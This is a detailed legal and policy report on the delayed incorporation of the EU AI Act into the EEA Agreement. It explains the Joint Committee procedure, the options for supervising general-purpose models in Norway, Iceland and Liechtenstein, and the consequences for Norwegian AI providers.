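# Incorporating the EU AI Act into the EEA Agreement: Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

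## How an EU law enters the EEA Agreement, and how far the AI Act has come

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, sets strict rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in recruitment, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models that others build into their own products, have separate duties. The EU adopted the law in June 2024, and its full title ends with the words "Text with EEA relevance" (*Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024).

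Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are not in the EU, but they take part in its single market through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA Agreement), a 1992 treaty in force since 1994. The Council of the EU describes the result as free movement of goods, services, people and capital (*EU relations with the European Economic Area*, 2026). The three countries are usually called the EEA EFTA states because they also belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose fourth member, Switzerland, stayed out of the EEA.

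The EEA Agreement sets common rules for the shared market through annexes that list the EU acts in force across the whole area. The agreement contained 1,875 acts when Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, approved it in 1992 (Stortinget, 2025). The parties have added about 14,700 since, and 8,479 of those were still in force in March 2025.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state because the member states agreed to this in the EU's treaties. The EEA EFTA states have not agreed to this, so a new regulation has no legal force for them until the EEA Joint Committee, a body of representatives from the EU and the three states, adds it to the EEA Agreement. This step is called incorporation. Each state then gives the act effect in its national law, which is called implementation. The AI Act has not yet been incorporated.

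Supervision is also split, under what is called the two-pillar system. The European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice supervise the member states. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) and the EFTA Court supervise Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which did not want to be subject to institutions in which they have no seat. This causes little trouble when an EU act leaves enforcement to national authorities. But when an act lets the Commission investigate or fine companies directly, as the AI Act does for general-purpose models, someone has to decide who will hold that power on the EFTA side.

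### The procedure, step by step

Article 98 of the *Agreement on the European Economic Area* allows the Joint Committee to amend the annexes by decision, under the rules in Articles 99 to 104. Much of the daily work is based on practice, and it begins before the EU adopts a law. Under Article 99, the Commission consults experts from the EEA EFTA states while it drafts a law, as it does experts from EU member states. The three governments can also submit comments, but they have no vote.

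The three states must then decide, with help from the EFTA Secretariat, whether the act is EEA-relevant, meaning that its subject falls within the fields the agreement covers. These include the single market but not foreign policy, the common agricultural policy or most police and justice cooperation. The Commission marks the proposals it considers EEA-relevant under their titles, but this is only an opinion. According to the EEA Joint Committee's *State of Decision Making in the EEA January* (2025), the EFTA side identified 495 acts in 2024 in Subcommittee I, which deals mainly with goods, excluded 116 and submitted 378 to the EU side. The judgement has also become harder. In its work programme for EU and EEA affairs, *Arbeidsprogrammet for EU- og EØS-saker 2026*, the Norwegian Government complains of large packages that mix clearly relevant acts with irrelevant ones, with a grey zone in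 between.

Scrutiny in the three capitals overlaps with this. In Norway, the responsible ministry writes an "EEA note" on the act, and a special committee of officials comments. They ask what the act would change in national law, what it would cost, whether parliament must consent, and whether the act needs adaptation text, which is wording in the Joint Committee's decision that alters how the act applies to the EEA EFTA states. Liechtenstein, with some 40,000 inhabitants, has to process the same acts as Norway. All three states have to finish, because Article 93(2) requires them to speak with one voice in the Joint Committee.

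The EFTA Secretariat then prepares a draft decision, often only a page or two long, which names the act, the annex and any adaptations. Talks with the Commission follow, and the EU has to settle its own position. The Commission can do this alone if the draft merely extends an EU act with technical changes. If the draft goes further, the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must adopt the position. The Commission went through the Council for the EU's regulation on crypto-asset markets, where the draft divided supervisory roles between EU authorities and ESA, following a model from financial services. The AI Act raises a similar question about who supervises whom, so its draft will probably have to go through the Council as well.

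The Joint Committee adopts acts by consensus between the EU on one side and the three states on the other, so a single government can hold up an act for everyone. The committee usually meets eight times a year, according to the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*.

### Articles 103, 7 and 102

Some decisions do not take effect when the committee adopts them, because they can bind a state only after it has met requirements in its own constitution, typically a vote in parliament. In such cases the state enters a reservation under Article 103. Norway's rule is in Article 26 of its Constitution. The Norwegian Government (2026) applied it in July to the EU's defence industry programme, which needed the Storting's consent because it required a change in the law, cost money and was a matter of particular importance. Such reservations are rare. In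 2024, 388 acts entered the agreement through Subcommittee I, and the three states indicated constitutional requirements for only three decisions in that subcommittee.

Under Article 103, a decision that names a date enters into force on that date if every state with a reservation has by then notified the others that it has met its requirements. Otherwise the decision enters into force on the first day of the second month after the last notification. For example, if the last notification came on 10 September, the act would bind the three states from 1 November.

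If six months pass without notification, the decision applies provisionally, unless a state declares that it cannot accept provisional application. If a state makes that declaration or refuses to ratify, the affected part of the annex is suspended one month later, but never before the act applies in the EU. States nevertheless overrun the six-month limit. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) counted 26 decisions past it on 15 April 2026, up from 19 the previous October.

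Once a decision is in force, Article 7 governs how each state must implement it. A directive leaves the state free to choose the form and method, but a regulation must become part of national law "as such", so a parliament may not change it or adopt only parts of it. In Norway and Iceland this still requires a national legal act, usually a short provision giving the regulation the force of law with the adaptations the Joint Committee agreed. In Liechtenstein an incorporated regulation applies without such an act.

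Article 102 requires the Joint Committee to decide as close as possible to the EU's adoption of an act, so that the rules can start to apply at the same time throughout the EEA. If the parties cannot agree, the committee must look for other ways to keep the EEA Agreement working, such as recognising existing national law as equivalent. It has six months from the date the matter came before it, or until the EU act enters into force if that is later. After that, the part of the annex that the new act directly affects is considered provisionally suspended, with effect six months later, unless the committee decides otherwise. People and companies keep the rights they have already acquired.

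Suspension is a serious threat because it would take away market access under rules that already work, but it is unlikely. The parties have generally preferred to leave difficult acts pending. The Joint Committee's report of May 2026 still lists a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food among the matters under discussion. The time limit in Article 102 starts only when a matter comes before the committee, so an act can spend years in preparation without triggering it.

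### The AI Act on this route

The Commission did not mark its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act as EEA-relevant, but Norway still submitted a position during the public consultation that summer. The marking first appeared in the text the Council agreed on 6 December 2022, and in autumn 2023 a Norwegian government working group also concluded that the act was EEA-relevant. This history comes from the ministry's EEA note of 2 December 2024, reproduced in *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, an entry on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation.

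There is little doubt that the Act is relevant to the EEA. One of its two legal bases is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the standard basis for harmonising single-market law (the other concerns personal data). The Act also amends older product and transport legislation, including a railway directive from a package that the Storting agreed in 2021 to incorporate into the EEA Agreement. The missing EEA-relevance mark may have caused some delay at the start, but it does not explain the present delay, because Norway had decided that the Act was relevant before the EU adopted the final text.

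In the 2024 note, the ministry judged the Act relevant and acceptable, except for provisions on law enforcement and criminal procedure, which it considered outside the agreement. It also identified powers of EU bodies that would need adaptation text. It announced an Article 103 reservation because the Act requires new legislation and affects budgets and the organisation of government. The ministry wrote that the regulation must be incorporated "as such", with no changes beyond the adaptations, but it mistakenly cited Article 7(b), which covers directives, instead of Article 7(a), which covers regulations. It said Norway would prioritise rapid implementation to avoid a mismatch with the EU.

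A mismatch between EU and Norwegian rules still arose. On 2 August 2026, when more of the Act's rules began to apply in the EU, the news agency NTB reported that the Norwegian law was not yet in place (*Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*, Digi.no, 2026).

In the latest official statement, dated 12 November 2026, the ministry wrote that the AI Act was not yet part of the EEA Agreement and that it had not settled on a date for giving the Act effect in Norwegian law. The statement is in a note, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), on an implementing regulation of July 2026 that sets procedural rules for the Commission's evaluations of general-purpose models and for its fines. The ministry wrote that any adaptations to that regulation would be considered when the AI Act itself is incorporated. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU regulation that amended the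 Act from 27 July 2026, also needs to be incorporated. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the Norwegian government opened a consultation on those changes on 30 October.

Europalov's log of events for the AI Act runs to 16 November 2026 and contains no Joint Committee decision. Its newest entry concerns a request for interpretation that reached the EU's Court of Justice in July, so the Court may rule on parts of the Act before it becomes binding in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

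The Joint Committee meets next on 10 December 2026. In *Nye EU-regler kommer til Norge*, Ulvin (2026) reports, based on the Foreign Ministry's list, that the Norwegian government plans to have 99 acts incorporated that day. The acts Ulvin singles out concern charging stations, greenwashing and sustainability ratings. A decision on the AI Act at that meeting would be surprising, because four weeks earlier the ministry still spoke of incorporation in open-ended terms. The Norwegian Government's *Oversikt over vedtatte EU-rettsakter med antatt EØS-relevans* (2025), a list of acts that the EU has adopted and the EEA has not, distinguishes acts under assessment in the EEA EFTA states from acts whose draft decision is already under discussion with the EU. The ministry did not specify in its November note which stage the AI Act has reached.

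### The queue

Many other EU acts are also waiting to be incorporated. An act joins the official backlog when its EU compliance date has passed and the Joint Committee has not yet incorporated it. The EEA Joint Committee (2025) counted 615 such acts on 1 October 2025. By 8 April 2026 the number had fallen to 595, of which 214 were less than six months late. In September 2026 it was 671, the highest level ever, compared with 506 in 2014, according to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*.

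In November 2025 the EEA Council, where ministers meet twice a year, acknowledged important progress but found the backlog still high. According to Energi og Klima's *EU-politiker Villy Søvndal om Norges EØS-etterslep*, the draft conclusions for its meeting of 17 November 2026 also described the backlog as high and pressed for faster work, particularly on energy law.

The Commission and EFTA explain the delay differently. Nicolas von Lingen, who heads the Commission's unit for the EEA countries, told a seminar in Brussels in September that the agreement does not provide for an inherent time lag and that this is a matter of legal obligation. Marit Schage Andria, who directs the internal market division at EFTA, pointed to the volume and complexity of EU law. EFTA registered a record 807 new acts in 2025, compared with 300 to 400 a year a decade ago.

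The text of Article 102 supports Von Lingen, but the figures lend some support to Schage Andria. The EEA Joint Committee (2025) incorporated 624 acts in 2023 and 557 in 2024. If the three states excluded new acts in 2025 at Subcommittee I's 2024 rate of just under a quarter, about 620 of the 807 would remain. That is about as many as the committee incorporated in 2023, which would leave no capacity for older acts. The AI Act is also the kind of law Schage Andria had in mind, since it covers product safety, data protection, policing and telecoms and so involves several ministries in each country.

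The AI Act does not seem to be politically disputed. In its May 2026 report, the Joint Committee did not name it among the files on which discussions had stalled or dragged on. Those files included the electricity market rules that Norway has put on hold, the competition directives and the genetically modified food regulation.

Other large EU laws have taken longer. The EU adopted the Data Governance Act in May 2022, and a decision at the end of 2025 added it to the agreement. The EU's carbon border levy dates from May 2023, and the decision extending it to Norway and Iceland took effect on 18 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026). Each took about three and a half years. At that pace, the AI Act would enter the agreement around the end of 2027, but two cases are too few for a confident forecast,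 and the Norwegian reservation could add months between the committee's decision and its entry into force.

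## Supervision of general-purpose AI models, police use of AI and the other adaptations needed

The parties have to agree on adaptation text before the Joint Committee can decide on the AI Act, but neither side appears to have published a draft. The best official evidence is the Norwegian ministry's note of December 2024, reproduced by Europalov, which identifies the provisions likely to cause difficulty. Article 75(1) and Articles 88 to 93 give supervisory powers to an EU body, and the ministry concluded that both transfer authority and need adaptation text. Article 74(8), on the supervision of AI in policing and justice, also needs adaptation text because those fields lie outside the EEA Agreement. The ministry proposed no wording, so earlier Joint Committee decisions are the main guide to what the parties might choose.

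### A model provider in Oslo

Suppose a company in Oslo trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it in Norway and the EU. If the company were in Stockholm, the Swedish authorities would have almost no say over the model, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission entrusts this work to its AI Office.

A case might start with a complaint from a business that has built a product on the model (Article 89), or with a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists (Article 90). The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91) and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself (Article 92). Under Article 93 it can require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover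 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 of 20 July 2026 sets the procedure. According to the ministry's summary on Europalov, the Commission must keep any demand for access to a model proportionate to its purpose, but it may forbid the provider from logging what the evaluators do if the integrity of the evaluation requires it. Independent outside experts can do the evaluation, and the provider may object to them. The Commission can use its powers before it formally opens a case. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding. A provider facing a fine has the right to see the file and reply in writing.

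This procedure gives national authorities no new tasks. Orders and fines against a company in Norway are acts of public power, which Norwegian bodies normally exercise. If the Joint Committee added the Act unchanged, this power would transfer to the Commission, and the company could appeal only to the EU's courts. Norway appoints no members of the Commission and no judges to those courts.

The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so the Commission can already act against the Oslo company in that market, just as it can against an American one. The adaptation text has to specify who decides for the Norwegian market and who may enforce decisions in Norway.

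In November 2026 the ministry said that Norway has few or no providers of such models. The Oslo company is therefore largely hypothetical for now, but the question still matters because Norwegians use foreign models. If the AI Office orders an American company to withdraw a model from the EU market, someone has to decide whether the order also applies in Norway.

Article 75(1) originally let the AI Office supervise an AI system, as well as the model underneath it, if the same provider had developed both. (The 2024 note names the AI Board, an advisory body of national representatives, but the regulation gives the power to the AI Office.) The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) made this power exclusive and extended it to systems and models from the same corporate group, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still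 supervise systems built on a provider's own model in certain fields, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

So if the Oslo company builds a recruitment tool on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. But if a firm in Bergen builds the same tool on an unrelated American company's model, the Norwegian authority supervises the tool.

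The omnibus also sets out powers that were not in the text the ministry assessed in 2024. AI Office officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can also impose penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of non-compliance. The right of entry covers only premises "located in the Union", so without adaptation it would not cover an office in Oslo.

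### Three ways to divide the power

A strict two-pillar system would give ESA the AI Office's powers over providers in the three states, and providers could appeal to the EFTA Court. Competition law has worked like this since the 1990s. In 2020 ESA fined Telenor, the Norwegian telecoms company, about €112 million for abusing its market position, and the EFTA Court upheld the fine in 2022.

This option would best protect independence, since ESA would form its own view of each case, but it would probably also be the slowest. ESA inspected Telenor in 2012, more than seven years before the fine, in a field it knows well. It has no comparable experience of testing AI models, and hiring specialists would be hard to justify for a market with few or no providers. ESA and the AI Office might also reach different conclusions about the same model.

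Financial services offer a compromise, which the finance ministers of the EU and the EEA EFTA states agreed on in October 2014. ESA would take the binding decisions for the three states, but on the basis of drafts from the EU's financial supervisory agencies. Joint Committee decisions still refer to that agreement, including one that appeared on EUR-Lex (2026) in March. The Council of the EU's *Draft Decision of the EEA Joint Committee amending Annex IX (Financial services)* (2025) shows in detail how the model works for crypto-assets, where the agencies involved are the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The right-hand column below applies the same model to the AI Act and is an inference, since no official has publicly proposed it.

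| Step | Crypto-assets decision | The same pattern for a model provider in Oslo |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Clause (g): ESA decides "without undue delay" on a draft from EBA or ESMA, which may act on its own initiative or at ESA's request | ESA issues the order or fine on a draft from the AI Office |
| Inspection | Clauses (zw) and (zx): ESA investigates and inspects, and EBA officials may take part | ESA enters the premises, accompanied by AI Office staff |
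| Hearing | Clause (zzg): EBA hears the company before drafting, and ESA may use only findings on which the company could comment | The AI Office hears the provider and then sends ESA its draft |
| Appeal | Clauses (zv) to (zx): the EFTA Court reviews ESA's decisions | The provider appeals to the EFTA Court |
| Proceeds of fines | Clause (zze): a committee of the EFTA states decides where the money goes | The money does not go automatically to the EU budget |

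The crypto-assets decision also suggests how the EEA could handle foreign models. ESA supervises issuers established in the three states, but clauses (zn) and (zo) also add ESA to the articles that let the EU agencies temporarily ban or restrict a product. If the same pattern were followed for AI, an AI Office order withdrawing an American model from the EU market would take effect in Norway through a matching decision by ESA.

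ESA's independence under this model is debatable. Clause (g) does not oblige it to accept a draft unchanged, but the EU agency employs the specialists, hears the company and writes the text, so ESA would rarely be able to decide otherwise. The AI Act adds a complication because the AI Office is part of the Commission, whereas EBA and ESMA are separate agencies. ESA, which was set up as the Commission's counterpart, would be taking decisions that the Commission had drafted.

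The extra step need not take long in a single case. If the danger is urgent, clause (zzg) allows ESA to take an interim decision before hearing the company, which would suit the emergency measures in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. Agreeing on the clauses takes longer. The EU adopted its crypto-assets regulation in May 2023, but the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2024) came only in December 2024, although it essentially replicated an existing model. Later rules add further delays, and the EEA Joint Committee (2026) took eight months to incorporate crypto-assets rules that the Commission had adopted in June 2025.

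The quickest arrangement would be for the Commission to decide for the whole EEA, as it already does in merger control. Under Article 57 of the EEA Agreement, the Commission alone decides on mergers large enough to fall under the EU's merger regulation, and the EU's Court of Justice reviews its decisions. In 2014 the Commission fined the Norwegian salmon farmer Marine Harvest €20 million for completing a takeover before it had clearance. Even in merger cases, ESA carries out inspections in the three states at the Commission's request.

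A single decision for all 30 countries would suit AI models, because providers usually release the same version everywhere. But Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein would have no institution of their own in the process, and this option raises the hardest constitutional questions.

### What the constitutions allow

Section 115 of Norway's Constitution lets the Storting transfer powers in a limited field to an international organisation. A transfer requires a three-quarters majority with at least two-thirds of the members present, so in a full chamber of 169 members, 43 votes against can block it. Norway must also belong to the organisation or be joining it. Norway takes part in ESA but not in the EU, so the Storting can use section 115 to transfer powers to ESA but not to the Commission.

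For smaller transfers, the Storting has long relied on its ordinary power to approve treaties under section 26, which needs only a simple majority. The transfer must not be very intrusive (*lite inngripende*), a condition that comes from practice rather than the text. Norway's Supreme Court accepted the practice in a 2021 advisory opinion on rules that let the EU's railway agency issue certain approvals for Norway. It did so again in a 2023 judgment on energy rules under which ESA takes decisions based on drafts from the EU's energy agency, ACER.

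Those energy decisions go to Norway's energy regulator. Decisions under the financial-services model can go directly to companies, and the Storting used section 115 when it approved that model in 2016. The AI Act looks closer to the financial-services model because it allows direct orders, inspections and large fines. But one argument for section 26 is that the field is narrow and hardly any Norwegian companies are in it. The ministry's 2024 note did not discuss which majority the Storting would need.

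If the Commission decided for the whole EEA, section 26 would be the only route. It would be difficult to describe a power to fine companies 3 per cent of their turnover as not very intrusive when Norway has no seat in the Commission. The merger precedent is weaker than it seems, because the merger powers came with the EEA Agreement itself, which the Storting approved by a three-quarters majority in 1992.

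Iceland's constitution has no equivalent of section 115. Icelandic lawyers generally accept that the state may transfer limited powers under the EEA Agreement, but they disagree about how far such transfers can go, especially when they give EU bodies direct powers. This was one reason the 2014 compromise gave ESA the power to make binding decisions. The same concern would apply to the AI Office, and an objection from Iceland would also delay Norway.

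ESA therefore seems most likely to decide on drafts from the AI Office. This arrangement gives the AI Office's specialists the main role and keeps the formal decision and the appeal on the EFTA side. The Storting and Iceland's parliament have already approved such an arrangement in another field.

### Police use of face recognition

Suppose the police in Oslo want to run live face recognition on the cameras at the central station. In an EU country, Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act would forbid this except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious cases. National law must also permit the use, and a court or an independent authority must normally authorise it in advance. Article 26(10) sets separate conditions for searching recorded footage for a suspect. Article 74(8) requires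 supervision by the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions.

The Act's rules on police use of AI would not automatically apply to Norwegian police when the Act enters the EEA Agreement, because the Agreement does not cover police and justice cooperation. It does not cover border and passport control either, so the Act's rules for AI in migration and border control, such as systems that assess asylum applications, would also be affected. Military uses do not raise this problem because the Act itself exempts them.

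The boundary is hard to draw because a company that sells a face-recognition system to the police is trading in the single market. Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and documentation, apply to the seller. The ministry did not list the provisions it would exclude, apart from Article 74(8).

The Joint Committee could follow the Act's treatment of Ireland and Denmark, which have special arrangements in EU justice policy. Recitals 40 and 41 list the provisions that do not bind them for that reason. The list includes the ban on live face recognition and its exceptions, the rule on recorded footage and, as far as they concern police work, the bans on certain kinds of crime prediction and biometric categorisation. It does not include the requirements for suppliers. If the committee copied the list, suppliers would therefore face the same product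 rules in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as in the EU, but each of the three states would decide how its police may use the products. The committee would still have to deal with Article 74(8), which is not on the list.

Some of the excluded provisions might still come to apply in Norway through its Schengen agreements. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the Schengen area, where countries have abolished routine checks at their shared borders, through agreements separate from the EEA Agreement. When the EU adopts a law that develops the Schengen rules, the three states take it over under those agreements, without involving the EEA Joint Committee or ESA, as they did with the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing.

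It is an open question whether parts of the AI Act are Schengen-relevant in this sense. The ministry said in 2024 that it would examine this with the Ministry of Justice. The text of the Act suggests that the EU did not consider them Schengen-relevant, because it has no recitals like those in the 2016 directive, which state that the directive develops the Schengen rules as regards Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

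If the provisions fall outside both sets of agreements, Norway can still adopt similar rules for its police in national law. It is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to private life by using face recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester on the Moscow metro. The judgment limits police use of the technology, but it is much less specific than Article 5.

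### The AI Board and the Charter of Fundamental Rights

The AI Act also sets up a European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which each EU member state has one representative. The board advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. Without adaptation text, the three states would have to follow the Act but would have no right to a seat, although the board can invite outsiders to its meetings.

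The closest precedent is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When the Joint Committee incorporated the GDPR in July 2018, it gave the three states' authorities the same rights and duties on the board as the authorities of EU members, except that the three states' authorities may not vote or stand for election as chair or deputy chair. The board records their positions separately.

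Authorities without a vote can still have influence. In 2023 Norway's data protection authority temporarily banned Meta from using personal data for behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram in Norway, then asked the European Data Protection Board for an urgent decision. The board instructed the Irish authority, which supervises Meta in the EU, to impose a ban covering the whole EEA. Not having a vote would probably matter less to the three states on the AI Board, which mainly gives advice, than on the data protection board, which can bind national authorities.

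The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights poses a less visible problem because it is not part of the EEA Agreement. The AI Act aims to protect the rights in the Charter, and according to the omnibus, the AI Office must comply with the Charter when it uses its new powers. The ministry noted in 2024 that the Charter is outside the Agreement but largely corresponds to the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all three states.

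For a company facing a fine, the difference between the Charter and the Convention may be small. In 2012, the EFTA Court held that Norway's postal company, which ESA had fined under competition rules, was entitled to the Convention's guarantees of a fair trial in criminal matters. The difference is larger for discrimination, a central risk with AI in recruitment. The Charter prohibits discrimination as a right in itself, while Article 14 of the Convention applies only in connection with another Convention right.

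Routine adaptations could widen that gap. In several articles of the crypto-assets regulation, the Council of the EU's draft replaces references to EU law with references to the EEA Agreement. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can access documentation about AI systems. If the Joint Committee made the same replacement in Article 77, the article would no longer cover the EU's directives on racial equality and on equal treatment in employment, because neither is part of the EEA Agreement. Norway has its own equality legislation, but the adaptation text or the Norwegian AI bill would have to give the same access to the body that enforces that legislation.

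## What the delay means for a company selling AI in Norway and in the EU

Until the parties agree on these adaptations, the AI Act applies in Sweden but not in Norway. The gap is growing because the Act takes effect in the EU in stages, and each stage adds rules that Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein do not have. The table shows the position in December 2026, including the changes from the Digital Omnibus on AI.

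| Date | What starts to apply | In the EU now? | In the three states now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI (eased in July 2026) | Yes | No |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | Yes | No |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example for chatbots and deepfakes; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Yes | No |
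| 2 December 2026 | New in the omnibus: prohibitions on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. Its grace period for marking AI-generated content also ends, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Yes | No |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Not yet | No |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) | Not yet | No |
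| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) | Not yet | No |
| 2 August 2030 | End of the grace period for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Not yet | No |

The newest prohibitions, which took effect in 2026, target "nudification" apps (EUbusiness, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force*, 2026). A company breaks them if it sells a system intended for nudification, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Selling such an app only in Norway does not breach the AI Act, although Norwegian criminal and data protection law still limit what people may do with it.

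### Why the omnibus must also be incorporated

The omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), is a separate regulation labelled "Text with EEA relevance". Changes to an EU act do not enter the EEA Agreement automatically. If the Joint Committee incorporated only the 2024 text, the three states would get the AI Act as it stood before July 2026, without the new prohibitions and with the old high-risk dates.

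That could make the rules in Norway stricter than in the EU. If the 2024 text took effect in Norway in December 2027, both start dates for its high-risk rules would already have passed. A manufacturer of medical devices would then have to meet those rules in Norway about eight months before it had to in the EU.

According to Teige, the Norwegian government is already preparing for the amended version, and its consultation paper attributes the postponement to late technical standards, guidance and national supervision. The simplest solution would be to incorporate both regulations on the same day. But the omnibus also amends the EU's aviation and machinery regulations, so the officials responsible for those fields have to examine it too.

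### A recruitment tool from Oslo

Suppose a firm in Oslo develops software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The Act exempts tools that perform only a narrow procedural task, but *The EU AI Act*, a guide for asset managers by the Norwegian law firm BAHR, points out that this exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people. A tool that scores applicants on their suitability profiles them, so the firm cannot rely on the exemption.

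The firm first sells the tool to an employer in Oslo that is hiring for its Oslo office. Article 2(1)(a), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service "in the Union", wherever the providers are based. The Act's definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service", set out in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, also refer to the Union. Norway is not in the Union, so the Act does not cover this sale.

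The employer then starts hiring for a branch in Stockholm. Its staff in Oslo run the tool and send the ranking to the branch manager, who decides whom to interview. Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act covers providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system) outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union". The Act can therefore cover both the Oslo firm and its customer, even though the firm has sold nothing in Sweden.

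Recital 22 of the Act narrows this rule to output that is intended for use in the EU. If the firm's contract limits the tool to hiring in Norway and the customer ignores the limit, the firm can reasonably argue that the Act does not cover it. The case is harder if an applicant living in Malmö applies for a job in Oslo. The employer uses the ranking in Norway, so Article 2(1)(c) probably does not apply. But Article 2 also mentions affected persons located in the Union, and it does not explain how the two provisions interact.

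Finally, the firm sells the tool to an employer in Stockholm. This places the system on the EU market, so the Act applies under Article 2(1)(a), whatever its status in Norway. Some duties apply immediately. If the tool interviews applicants through a chatbot, they must be told they are dealing with a machine. The tool may not infer applicants' emotions from their faces or voices, because the Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, where the Act bans emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons.

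The heavier duties start on 2 December 2027. The firm will need a risk management system, technical documentation, data quality controls and a design that allows human oversight. It must also assess whether the tool complies with the Act and register the tool in an EU database.

The timing of the first Swedish sale matters because of a grace period in Article 111(2). If the firm has lawfully placed at least one unit of the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A sale in Oslo does not count while Norway is outside the Act's market. So if the firm sells only in Norway until 2028, it must comply fully from its first sale in Stockholm, while a Swedish competitor with an equally old product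 need not. The competitor's advantage may be short-lived, since software companies often change their products.

### What it costs to be outside

Until the Act is incorporated into the EEA Agreement, it treats Norway as a third country, like the United States or Japan. A Norwegian provider must therefore appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling a high-risk system there (Article 22), an expense that providers based in the EU do not have. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the required documents, keep them available to the authorities for ten years, and end the arrangement if the provider breaks the Act.

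This duty starts for the recruitment tool in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. If the Act takes effect in Norway before then, the firm will never need a representative. Providers of general-purpose models have had a similar duty since August 2025, with an exception for some open-source models.

The delay also affects resellers. If a Swedish company sells the tool under the Norwegian firm's name, it is an importer under the Act. From December 2027 the reseller must check that the firm has carried out the conformity assessment and must put its own name and address on the product or its documents. Once the EEA counts as one market for the Act, the reseller will be a distributor, with lighter duties. Until then, it has a reason to prefer a product from another EU country.

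Norwegian conformity assessment bodies, which test and certify products, already certify medical devices for the whole EEA because the EU's medical devices regulation is part of the EEA Agreement. But under the omnibus, only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out the third-party assessments the Act requires, and Norway cannot designate any until the Act is incorporated. The EU could open the work to Norwegian bodies through a separate agreement, but negotiating one would make little sense while incorporation is pending. A Norwegian manufacturer of AI-based medical devices may therefore have to use a body in the EU for the AI part of its certification.

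This does not affect the recruitment tool, because the Act lets providers of such tools assess conformity themselves. Under the omnibus, bodies can seek designation for regulated products and biometric systems, but not for recruitment tools.

### The law that applies in Oslo

The sale in Oslo is still subject to Norwegian law. Karianne Tung, then minister for digitalisation, told the news agency NTB in August 2026 that data protection law, the Penal Code and copyright law continue to apply to AI, as Digi.no reported. Of these, data protection law matters most for a recruitment tool. Norway's Personal Data Act gives the GDPR the force of law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Norway*, so applicants in Oslo and Stockholm have largely the same rights over their data.

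The employer needs a legal basis for processing the applications, must tell applicants how it uses their data and will usually have to assess the risks in advance. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking of applicants if the employer never looks beyond the top ten names.

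Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act prohibits discrimination in hiring, including indirect discrimination through rules that look neutral. It also bars employers from collecting information about an applicant's religion, ethnicity or pregnancy, with narrow exceptions. If an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that none took place.

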